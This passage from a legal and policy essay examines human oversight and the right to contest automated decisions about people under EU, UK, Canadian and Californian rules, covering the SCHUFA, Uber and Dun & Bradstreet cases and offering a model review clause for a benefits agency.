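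These findings come from voluntary conversations, and the ICO acknowledges that it did not audit anyone or examine what happened to candidates. Employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem may well be more common among other employers. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

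### When a score is the decision

In the hiring cases, one organisation buys the tool and uses it. Credit scoring splits the process between two companies, raising the question of which one makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice answered that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

A bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data the score was based on. The agency told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decisions.

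The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could escape the rules on automated decisions because its score was only a preparatory step, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

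The court's test is sound because it looks at how much a score influences the decision, whatever the job titles of the people involved. Its weak point is the word "strongly", for which the court set no percentage. A lender that refuses 98% of people with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70% might plausibly say that its staff weigh other things. Organisations can at least measure their own figure. If a hiring manager rejects nearly every candidate whom a vendor's tool marks red, the vendor may itself be making decisions under EU law. British courts may take the ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit.

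Regulators and courts have since taken further action on credit scoring. PPC Land lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling that certain automated credit indicators were unlawful, and an August 2026 Berlin judgment against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### Choosing the moment

Once an organisation knows that a decision is significant, it must choose when a person acts. The four main options differ most in what happens if the overseer does nothing.

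| When the person acts | If the overseer does nothing | Conditions that favour it | Is the decision solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | The decision never takes effect | High stakes, harm that is hard to undo, time to wait | No, if the review is meaningful |
| Delay with a veto | The decision takes effect when the delay ends | Moderate volume, and people who can respond during the delay | Yes, unless someone meaningfully reviewed that case |
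| Live monitoring | Decisions keep taking effect | High speed and volume, with errors that show up as patterns | Yes |
| Review on request | The decision stands | Low stakes, easy reversal, high volume | Yes |

The last column follows from the ICO's tests, under which an overseer's silence does not count as an assessment. If an agency waits 14 days before sending out refusals, and staff may pull any file for review during that time, a person has been involved only in the cases that staff reviewed properly.

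Reversibility should matter most. If the organisation can fully undo a decision, a mistake causes the affected person some delay and trouble, and review on request may be enough. If it can't, someone should approve the decision before it takes effect. The test is whether the affected person can recover. The warehouse worker, for example, could not have fully recovered if she had lost her flat.

The need for speed justifies acting before human review only where waiting would do harm. A bank that suspects a thief is emptying an account has seconds to react, so its system has to freeze the account without asking first. The bank can still have an employee review the freeze within a few hours, whether or not the customer complains. Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018* has a similar arrangement for law enforcement. Where telling a suspect about an automated decision would obstruct an investigation,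 the authority may withhold the usual safeguards, but it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Automatic human review after the event is a useful addition to the four options because it does not depend on the affected person complaining.

Relying on people to request a human review is a serious weakness when the stakes are high. PPC Land reports research by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention. People who don't know about this right won't use it, and there is no reason to assume that the system makes fewer mistakes about them.

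The effect of a delay depends on whether the person already receives the payment. If the agency plans to stop an existing payment, a two-week delay keeps the money coming while the claimant explains herself. The warehouse worker was applying for a new payment, so every day of delay was a day without income. Before choosing a delay, an organisation should ask who would be harmed by it. The agency could pay applicants like her provisionally while it checks their claims, though it would then have to recover some money from those who turn out to be ineligible.

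High volume pushes organisations towards live monitoring or review on request. That is reasonable for film recommendations, but the number of decisions doesn't show how much each one matters to the person who receives it. It is better to divide decisions by how much they matter. If a quarter of the agency's 400 daily decisions are refusals, sending only those to staff leaves 100 files. One overseer would have nearly five minutes for each, compared with 72 seconds if she checked all 400.

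### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has turned some of these factors into a scoring scheme. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. The answers produce a percentage score that places the system in one of four levels.

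| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

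The directive considers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. A major advantage is that a department must commit in writing to how important a system is before it goes live, so it cannot decide after a complaint that the system was never important.

The warehouse worker's agency shows a weakness in the scheme, because officials could assign the same refusals to different levels. Officials who focus on being able to reinstate a refused payment would call the effects moderate and short-term, which points to level II, where the system may refuse people on its own. Officials who think about eviction and debt would call the effects hard to reverse, which points to level III, where a person must decide.

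Another problem is that the scoring can remove the requirement for a human decision. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about risk reduction, such as consultation and data quality, gets 15% taken off its raw impact score. If the agency's system has a raw score of 55%, which is level III, the deduction brings it to about 47%, which is level II, where a human decision is no longer required. Good testing may make wrong refusals rarer, but an eviction is still just as hard to reverse. An organisation that copies the scheme should let risk reduction lower the other requirements but keep the human decision.

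It should also score grants and refusals separately. Canada's immigration department has done something like this with visitor visas, using automation to approve the eligibility of routine applications and leaving every refusal to officers.

### The legal answers in the EU, Britain and California

Canada's directive binds only its own federal departments. Laws that apply to companies as well have taken three different approaches.

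Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, so readers long disagreed about whether it was a ban or only let people object. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. The difference is large in systems that decide many cases, where most people don't complain. Article 22 has three exceptions, and the one for contracts applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract.

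Britain used to have almost the same rule, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025) replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, and since February 2026 organisations may fully automate most significant decisions if they apply safeguards such as human intervention on request. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

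Britain still restricts solely automated significant decisions in two ways. Organisations may not use "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance, as their legal basis for these decisions. They may use special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion, only with the person's explicit consent, or when there is a substantial public interest and a contract or the law requires or allows the decision. An agency that decides on disability payments will nearly always use health data, so it needs a firmer legal basis than a shop that offers credit.

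In the law enforcement version of the rules, the *Data Protection Act 2018* allows the Secretary of State to declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that human involvement in certain cases does or does not count as meaningful. This power could settle hard cases quickly, but a government could also use it to count a quick glance at a screen as meaningful involvement.

California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, requires human corroboration of some decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. In ordinary language, corroborating a finding means supporting it with other evidence. On that understanding, a manager could corroborate a clocking-in system's list of late arrivals by checking the shift rota and asking the worker what happened, but not by rereading the list. This could be more demanding than a rule that only requires someone to review the output, and compliance could be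 easier to check afterwards because the other evidence leaves a record.

I think the British approach is defensible for decisions that people can easily reverse and will quickly notice.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest test of Article 22 so far began in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

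The case covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. If a system detected possible fraud, it temporarily blocked the driver's account, which stopped the driver from earning through Uber. Examples of suspicious behavior included taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's August 2026 Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to a permanent one.

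The Dutch authority found that no person took part in these decisions, that they significantly affected the drivers, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. It fined the company €824,990,000, which Sterling reports is the second-largest GDPR penalty, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

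Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

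The dispute over permanent deactivations is a question of fact, so the courts will have to examine what Uber's staff did. If employees reviewed each case and had the power to keep the driver on, the courts should overturn that part of the finding. The chance to dispute a suspension is a weaker defence, because it comes after the driver has lost income and so cannot show that a person took part in the decision. The count of 126 drivers covers only one reason for deactivation in one of the five years, and leaves out everyone the system suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, therefore overstates the amount per affected driver.

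The two kinds of deactivation also call for human review at different times. There is some case for suspending a suspected fraudster at once, as a bank might freeze an account, as long as an employee reviews the suspension the same day. Low ratings build up over weeks or months, so Uber could have waited for a person to approve each permanent removal. Under Britain's new rules, Uber could probably have automated both kinds if it informed drivers properly and gave them a real way to contest the result. The finding that it did not inform them would still have been a problem.

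Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and there is no final judicial decision, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published on 8 October 2026 by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection authorities. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

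### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The rule that Uber is contesting may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The conditions would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The main change is that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

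The Commission argues that companies need legal certainty. Under the present wording, a lender that wants to approve small loans in seconds must show that automation is necessary for the contract, and a critic can always reply that banks used human loan officers for centuries. If necessity is read that strictly, the contract exception covers almost nothing. The proposal would settle this dispute, and the customer could still ask for human intervention after the decision.

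The argument against the amendment is that the word "necessary" would lose most of its force. If automated decisions can count as necessary even when a person could make them, a company can build its contracts around automation and then call it necessary. Replacing the right with a list of conditions would also remove the default protection that a company has to overcome. These objections are stronger for dismissals and benefits than for small loans, where a customer may prefer a quick answer and can apply elsewhere. A narrower amendment could have named the kinds of contract for which speed matters to the customer.

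PPC Land suggests that the proposed text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. The text would have given Uber a better argument that automated deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers. Uber might still have lost the case, since it would still have needed to show that necessity, inform the drivers and offer them human intervention.

The EU has adopted the part of the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but that regulation did not change Article 22. The data protection part was still a proposal when PPC Land covered the Uber fine in August 2026. In mid-October, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described solely automated decisions as restricted under Article 22, so organisations in the EU should keep treating them as prohibited unless an exception applies.

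## How a right to cancel is written

An organisation that relies on one of those exceptions owes the affected person something in return. Where the exception is a contract or her consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires the organisation at least to let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The article leaves open how thorough the review must be and whether the decision stands in the meantime. Where the exception is a law that authorises the automation, as it usually would be for a benefits agency, Article 22(3) doesn't apply, and that law has to contain suitable safeguards of its own. Someone has to draft them, and will need to answer eight questions:

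1. Who can start the process: the affected person, an overseer who notices a mistake, or a regulator?
2. Which decisions does the right cover, and does it still apply if an employee approved the system's output?
3. What does the organisation tell the affected person, and when?
4. Does the reviewer decide the case afresh, or only look for an error in the original decision?
5. Can the reviewer change the result, and must they change it if it was wrong?
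6. How long does the organisation have, and what happens if it is late?
7. Does the decision stay in force during the review?
8. What does a cancellation restore?

Four other texts can serve as models alongside Article 22(3). Britain's Article 22C, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to the UK GDPR, covers significant decisions that are solely automated. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new rules are not retroactive, so an applicant whom a system refused in January 2026 has to rely on the old Article 22. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) protects people who find work through apps such as Uber's, and its new Consumer Credit Directive (*Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, 2023) applies to consumer lending. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations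 for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, applies when online platforms remove posts or suspend accounts.

Both directives are only now taking effect. Member states had to write the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026 and, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), apply the credit rules from 20 November 2026. A directive is addressed to governments, so a courier or a borrower normally relies on the national law that implements it. That law may be late, and for platform work it may also be more generous than the directive.

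| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | UK GDPR, Article 22C | Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Digital Services Act, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Affected person | Affected person | Worker or a representative | Consumer | User, or someone who reported content |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated and significant, under a contract or consent | Solely automated and significant | Significant decisions that a system takes or supports | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Limits on content, accounts, service or earnings, with or without automation |
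| What the person learns | The logic involved, under Article 15 | Information about the decision | An explanation, and written reasons for serious decisions by the day they take effect | That automation played a part and how to contest; an explanation on request | The decision, then a reasoned reply to the complaint |
| Fresh decision or error check | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Review of both the assessment and the decision | Whether the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
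| Duty to undo a wrong decision | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if it infringes the person's rights | Not stated | Yes |
| Time to answer | One month, or three in some cases, under Article 12 | One month, or three in some cases | Two weeks | Not stated | "Without undue delay" |
| Effect during the review | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the person gets back | Not stated | Not stated | A corrected decision, or compensation if correction is impossible | Not stated | The reversal of the decision |

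The worst gap is in the row on what happens during the review. Unless another law prevents this, a suspended courier stays suspended and a claimant whose benefit has stopped goes without it. An organisation that loses nothing while the decision stands also has little reason to review it quickly.

### Getting a review and getting a decision cancelled

A right to review obliges an organisation to look at a decision again. The organisation can find a mistake, leave the decision in place and still have met that obligation. A right to cancellation obliges it to undo the decision once the case meets some condition, and the drafter has to get that condition right. None of the five texts lets the affected person cancel a decision at will, and for benefits or credit none should, because every refused applicant would do it.

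Article 22(3), Article 22C and the Consumer Credit Directive expressly give people only a right to a review. Neither data protection article spells out a duty to reverse a decision, though a court might well hold that the right to "contest" one is pointless if the organisation can admit the mistake and change nothing. The GDPR's separate right to have wrong data corrected is of limited help, because an agency could correct a payroll entry without reversing the refusal it caused.

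Under Article 18(8) of the credit rules, a consumer can request and obtain human intervention wherever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing", and the European Parliament's summary of the directive describes the right in the same way. A lender therefore can't avoid the right by having a loan officer sign the refusal. The intervention consists of a clear explanation, a chance for the consumer to give her point of view, and a review. She may "request and obtain" the explanation but only "request" the review. A lender who argued from this difference that it could ignore the request would probably lose, because the review is part of an intervention that she is entitled to obtain. The article sets no deadline for the review and no test for when the lender must change its decision.

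Under Article 18(7) of the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender cannot use its own incorrect assessment of a borrower as a reason to cancel an existing loan or worsen its terms, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. Codes of AI ethics tend to overlook the need for such a limit. Clause 3.1 of Russia's code, for example, lets a person cancel significant decisions without distinguishing a harmful refusal from a grant that someone has come to depend on. A benefits agency with an unlimited power to cancel could use it mainly to take money back.

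The Digital Services Act contains a duty to cancel. A platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if a user's complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that a post was lawful and within the platform's rules, or that the user's conduct did not warrant the penalty. An obvious weakness is that the platform judges whether the grounds suffice, though it must give reasons and tell the user about out-of-court dispute settlement. Complaining is free, and users have at least six months to do so from the day they learn of the decision. The rule on who reviews complaints is also weak. Qualified staff must supervise the replies, and the platform may not produce them solely by automated means, but software can still do most of the reviewing.

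The Platform Work Directive is the most complete of the five. A courier can talk to a designated contact person who has the training and authority to explain a decision, and can then request a review. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringes the courier's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay adequate compensation where it can't. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Member states must protect couriers from retaliation for complaining, which matters because the same platform assigns their next day's work.

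Three details of the directive would be worth changing in any copy of it:

- The duty to correct depends on an infringement of rights, so a platform could concede that a suspension was a mistake but deny that it infringed any right. "Wrong" would be a better trigger than "infringes".
- The platform must correct the decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", while the two weeks for its reply start when it receives the request. If those words mean the original decision, a courier who complains on day 10 may get a reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.
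- The rules on explanation and review exclude people who are also "business users" under an EU regulation of 2019, broadly those who sell to consumers through a platform as a trade. Some self-employed workers may therefore fall outside them.

The directive requires a human being to make the most serious decisions, those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, rather than review them afterwards. This goes further than the arrangement that seemed defensible for Uber, in which the system suspends an account immediately for suspected fraud and a person checks the suspension the same day. Once national laws are in place, platforms in the EU will need someone available to decide on a suspension. The delay may let a fraudulent driver take a few more fares, but an honest driver won't lose a night's income because of a faulty GPS signal before anyone has looked at the case.

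In these texts, regulators act as enforcers. Data protection authorities can impose fines as large as those under the GDPR for breaches of the platform rules, but a fine does not reopen a driver's account. A drafter who wants an outside body to be able to cancel individual decisions has to write that power into the clause.

### What British law expects of the reviewer

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, fills in much of what Article 22C leaves out. It distinguishes human intervention, which the affected person requests after a solely automated decision, from human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect.

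The draft calls for much the same training, authority and record-keeping for both. It also says that a reviewer should have all the data and original facts that the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the affected person. The draft does not use the lawyers' distinction between making a fresh decision and checking for errors, but its instruction to consider new evidence suggests a fresh decision. A reviewer who looked only for a malfunction would miss a false payroll record that the system had processed correctly.

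Spot checks do not count as intervention because Article 22C gives the affected person something she can use, and she plays no part in a random audit. The reason they do not count as involvement is different.

The organisation must act on a request without undue delay, and at the latest within one month of receiving it. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the same person has made several, but it must tell her so and explain why within the first month. Treating one month as the normal waiting time would be a mistake, because an agency that could settle a case with one phone call and leaves it for 29 days has arguably delayed unduly. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards. They could sensibly use that power to set a shorter limit for benefits and wages.

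### The €10 phone contract

A person can't contest a decision she doesn't understand. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this a legal rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court calls CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

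CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company sued, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against it. The company had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She still received nothing further, because the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough.

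CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list other scores from the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score that the company disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

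The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that an affected person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the process is enough. The court tied this right directly to Article 22(3), which lets people give their point of view and contest a decision. Those rights do not fully protect people who must use them before they understand the reasons for the decision.

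Companies that build credit models fairly object that disclosing too much detail could expose a valuable model to competitors or teach applicants to game it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that, under the court's ruling, a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which assesses the claim, so the company no longer has the final say on what is secret. The ruling also completes the earlier SCHUFA judgment, which held that a credit score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment did not settle how much the affected person could find out.

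An explanation such as "Your former employer reported a payment in April, and we treated it as wages from a current job" would be enough for the warehouse worker, while "our records show that you are in employment" would not. The fuller explanation is hardly longer, and she could answer it in one sentence.

CK's case also shows why timing matters. She had wanted a phone, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg. The right she relied on, in Article 15 of the GDPR, applies only when someone requests an explanation. It is much better to include the explanation in the letter that announces the decision. British courts need not follow the judgment, but under the ICO draft, explanations should have roughly the same content: which factors contributed, whether profiling was involved, and whether another organisation's data influenced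 the result. For a loan, that could include the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. Under the draft, organisations should also tell people how to challenge a decision when they announce it, and use systems that leave an audit trail of the key decision points.

### When a machine recommends and an official signs

None of the rights in Article 22C apply if someone was meaningfully involved in the decision. Suppose an overseer at the benefits agency spends five minutes on the warehouse worker's file, agrees with the system and signs the refusal. The worker can still use whatever appeal benefits law provides, but Article 22C no longer gives her the right to receive information about the decision, obtain human intervention or contest the decision. She may never learn that a system recommended the refusal. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires even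 less human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not entirely automated if the process merely includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them.

If someone has already considered the case, a right to have a person consider it would seem to duplicate the work. That is a good reason for the rule to leave out human intervention, but not for it to leave out information. A claimant needs to know which facts counted against her whether a person or a system weighed them, because an official can rely on a false payroll record just as a system can.

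The common law may fill part of the gap for public bodies. Samiul Huq (2026), who is not the Huq who defended machine decisions, argues this in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, starting from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives, so it had to select pupils for the grammar schools before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary decided the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

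Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

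Samiul Huq applies the same duty to an official who relies on an AI recommendation. The more the decision rests on the recommendation, the more the official needs to know, besides the facts of the case, whether the system is suitable and reliable. If an official signs because the screen shows "employed", and nobody at the agency has checked how the system handles final holiday payments, the agency arguably lacks information central to the decision.

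The difficulty is that courts usually require little inquiry from public authorities. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that the authority mainly decides which inquiries to make, and that a court will not intervene just because further ones would have been sensible. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough where AI contributes heavily to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard can cover such decisions, since what a rational official needs to know already depends on the circumstances.

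Samiul Huq's version is easier for a judge to adopt because it requires no new test, but Craig's would protect claimants better. Under the existing standard, an agency with a thin test report from its software supplier could probably show that it had made some inquiry. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that good information matters more when an official has wider discretion, and rules on benefit eligibility often leave little discretion. *Tameside* binds public authorities but not banks or employers, and a claimant has to bring judicial review, usually without knowing that an AI system was involved.

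Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights asked what should count as a human contribution. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee concluded that the presence of a human in the loop is "not enough to constitute meaningful human ...". Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would also require the reviewer to have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

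If courts and the regulator adopted the committee's standard, the gap would shrink considerably. An overseer who just follows the system would not be meaningfully involved, so the decision would be solely automated and Article 22C would apply. But the claimant would still have to find out how the overseer worked. If the overseer did think independently, the claimant would have no right under Article 22C to be told why the decision went against her.

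The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that people often don't know that AI is used in ways that affect them, and that gaps in a "patchy and confused" legal landscape will leave some without redress. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and gave the government two months to respond. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the fundamental aim was to make sure people know when AI is used in decisions that affect them. These recommendations do not yet change anyone's rights. A drafter can get the same result now by copying the two EU directives, whose rights apply whether a system makes a decision or supports one.

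### A model clause for the benefits agency

The agency could adopt the following clause in its own rules, or a legislature could put it in the law that authorises the system.

1. **Scope.** This clause applies to every decision to refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim income support that an automated system made or recommended, even if an employee approved it.
2. **Notice.** The agency must tell the claimant in writing that a system took part, which facts decided the outcome, where each fact came from, and how to ask for a review. It must send this notice at least 14 days before it stops or reduces a payment.
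3. **Request.** The claimant, or anyone she authorises, may ask for a review within a year, by phone, online or in person. An employee of the agency or the public ombudsman may start one at any time.
4. **Review.** An employee who took no part in the decision must decide the case afresh on all the evidence, including anything that the claimant adds.
5. **Power.** The reviewer must cancel the decision unless the evidence shows that it was right. The reviewer needs nobody's approval to do so.
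6. **Deadline.** The agency must give a reasoned written answer within ten working days, or within five if the claimant is receiving no payment. If it is late, it must pay her as if the reviewer had cancelled the decision, until it answers.
7. **Payment during the review.** If the claimant asks for a review before a payment stops, the agency must continue the payment until it answers. It may reclaim money paid during a review only if she knowingly gave false information.
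8. **Restoration.** Within three working days of a cancellation, the agency must pay what it withheld. It must also refund charges that the decision caused, correct the data behind it, inform every body to which it sent the decision, and look for other claimants affected by the same error.

The scope comes from the two directives, and the duty to cancel comes from the Digital Services Act, though here the agency has to show that its decision was right. The limit on reclaiming money adapts the credit rule about loans already made. None of the five texts includes a consequence for lateness, but without one, the deadline could be enforced only if the claimant were willing to complain a second time.

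### One wrongly stopped benefit

Suppose the warehouse worker won her case and now receives income support every second Friday. In early September, a bakery in another town hires someone and mistypes the new employee's tax number, so that person's wages appear on the warehouse worker's record. The system classifies her as employed and recommends stopping her benefit. An overseer sees the recent wages on her record and agrees. The letter goes out on Monday 7 September.

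In Britain, Article 22C might not help her, because the overseer did consider the file. If the decision did count as solely automated, she could ask for human intervention. If she asked on Tuesday 15 September, the agency would have until 15 October to respond, or until 15 December if it could call the case complex. If the benefit stopped when the letter went out, she would miss two payments by the earlier date and seven by the later one, and Article 22C does not require the agency to pay her in the meantime.

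Under the model clause, the overseer's approval makes no difference. The letter has to name the bakery as the source of the wages, so she sees at once that the agency has confused her with someone else. A letter that mentioned only "a change in your circumstances" would not have shown her the mistake. Her benefit cannot stop before 21 September. She asks for a review on the 15th, so it continues until the agency answers, which it must do by the 29th. She receives her payments on 18 September and 2 October as usual.

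A clause that only required the reviewer to check the original decision for errors would fail here, because the system had matched the tax number correctly and applied the right rule. A reviewer who must decide afresh has to ask whether this woman has a job. The reviewer phones the bakery, learns the name of its new employee and cancels the decision. If the reviewer didn't also correct the data, the bakery's next payroll report would trigger the same letter a month later, so the duty to correct it matters as much to her as the cancellation.

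The clause costs the agency money when it was right to stop payments. A claimant who really has found work could ask for a review just to keep the money coming. With 14 days' notice and ten working days for the review, she would gain about two extra payments, and the agency could not reclaim the one made during the review unless she had lied. An agency that finds this too generous could make that payment recoverable in small instalments, but some people with good cases would then be too afraid of debt to ask for a review.

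The clause fails a claimant who doesn't open the letter. If the warehouse worker is in hospital until Monday 28 September, her benefit has already stopped and she misses the payment on 2 October. The agency must answer by 5 October, pay the arrears by 8 October and refund the bank's charge for a bounced rent payment, but it can't undo whatever a landlord did in the meantime. The agency could reduce this risk if, before stopping a payment, it phoned every claimant who had not replied. The call might reveal that she is in hospital and has never worked at a bakery.

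## How to build a system whose decisions can be cancelled

The model clause requires the agency to repay the money, correct the data and inform other bodies after a cancellation. To do this, the agency needs software that recorded at the time what the decision relied on and what followed from it.

Suppose the warehouse worker stays in hospital a week longer. The letter about the bakery wages goes out on 7 September, nobody phones her, and her benefit stops on 22 September. Two days later, the agency's debt program sends her a notice reclaiming the payment of 18 September, because she apparently had a job by then. On 28 September another program refers her case to the city's housing office, which pays part of her rent. The office cuts its contribution and tells her landlord why. She comes home on 5 October, finds the letters and asks for a review. On 12 October, 20 days after the benefit stopped,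 the reviewer cancels the stoppage.

If the reviewer could only change her status back to "eligible", her payments would resume on 16 October. But she would still be missing the payment of 2 October, the agency would still be demanding the debt, and the housing office would still be paying less of her rent.

### A holding period

A holding period is a fixed time between making a decision and letting it take effect. A held decision needs its own status that other programs do not treat as final. Otherwise the debt program might read the stoppage on 8 September and act on it two weeks early. A request for a review should freeze the decision. Releasing a held decision should be a separate step, which the software blocks if, for example, nobody has reached the claimant.

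The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) shows what can happen without a holding period. HMRC, the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. In 2025 it used airline data to look for claimants who had moved abroad. It suspended 23,794 people's payments as soon as it opened enquiries, then asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It later accepted 59% of them as eligible. Some of those it wrongly suspected had cancelled a trip, or had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border. HMRC says its staff made the suspensions and that it did not use automated decision-making, but an automated system that followed the same process would have done the same damage.

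Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends a payment, so it pays some ineligible people for longer. At the current rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, a month costs about £117 for each ineligible claimant. For the roughly 9,000 people found ineligible in the 2025 exercise, that would be just over £1 million, or somewhat more because many families have several children. That looks cheap compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved.

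A holding period works only if someone uses the time to check. In its pilot, HMRC checked payroll records for signs of a current British job before suspending anyone's payments. For the larger exercise, it moved this check to the end of the process because it had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to do it. When HMRC later ran a simpler version of the check, it cleared 5,327 people whose payments it had already stopped. The warehouse worker's holding period secured her payment of 18 September but did nothing else for her, because the agency spent the two weeks waiting for a reply.

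### A record of each decision

The reviewer who opens her file in October needs to see what the system and the overseer saw in September. The record of the stoppage should contain:

- the facts behind it, including the wages, the employer and the tax number that linked them to her;
- the version of the system and the rule it applied;
- what the system recommended and what the overseer decided;
- the overseer's name and reasons;
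- the dates on which the notice went out and the decision took effect.

The software should copy the facts into the record, not just link to the payroll database. Once the bakery fixes the tax number, the link will show only the corrected number, and nobody will be able to tell why the agency stopped her benefit.

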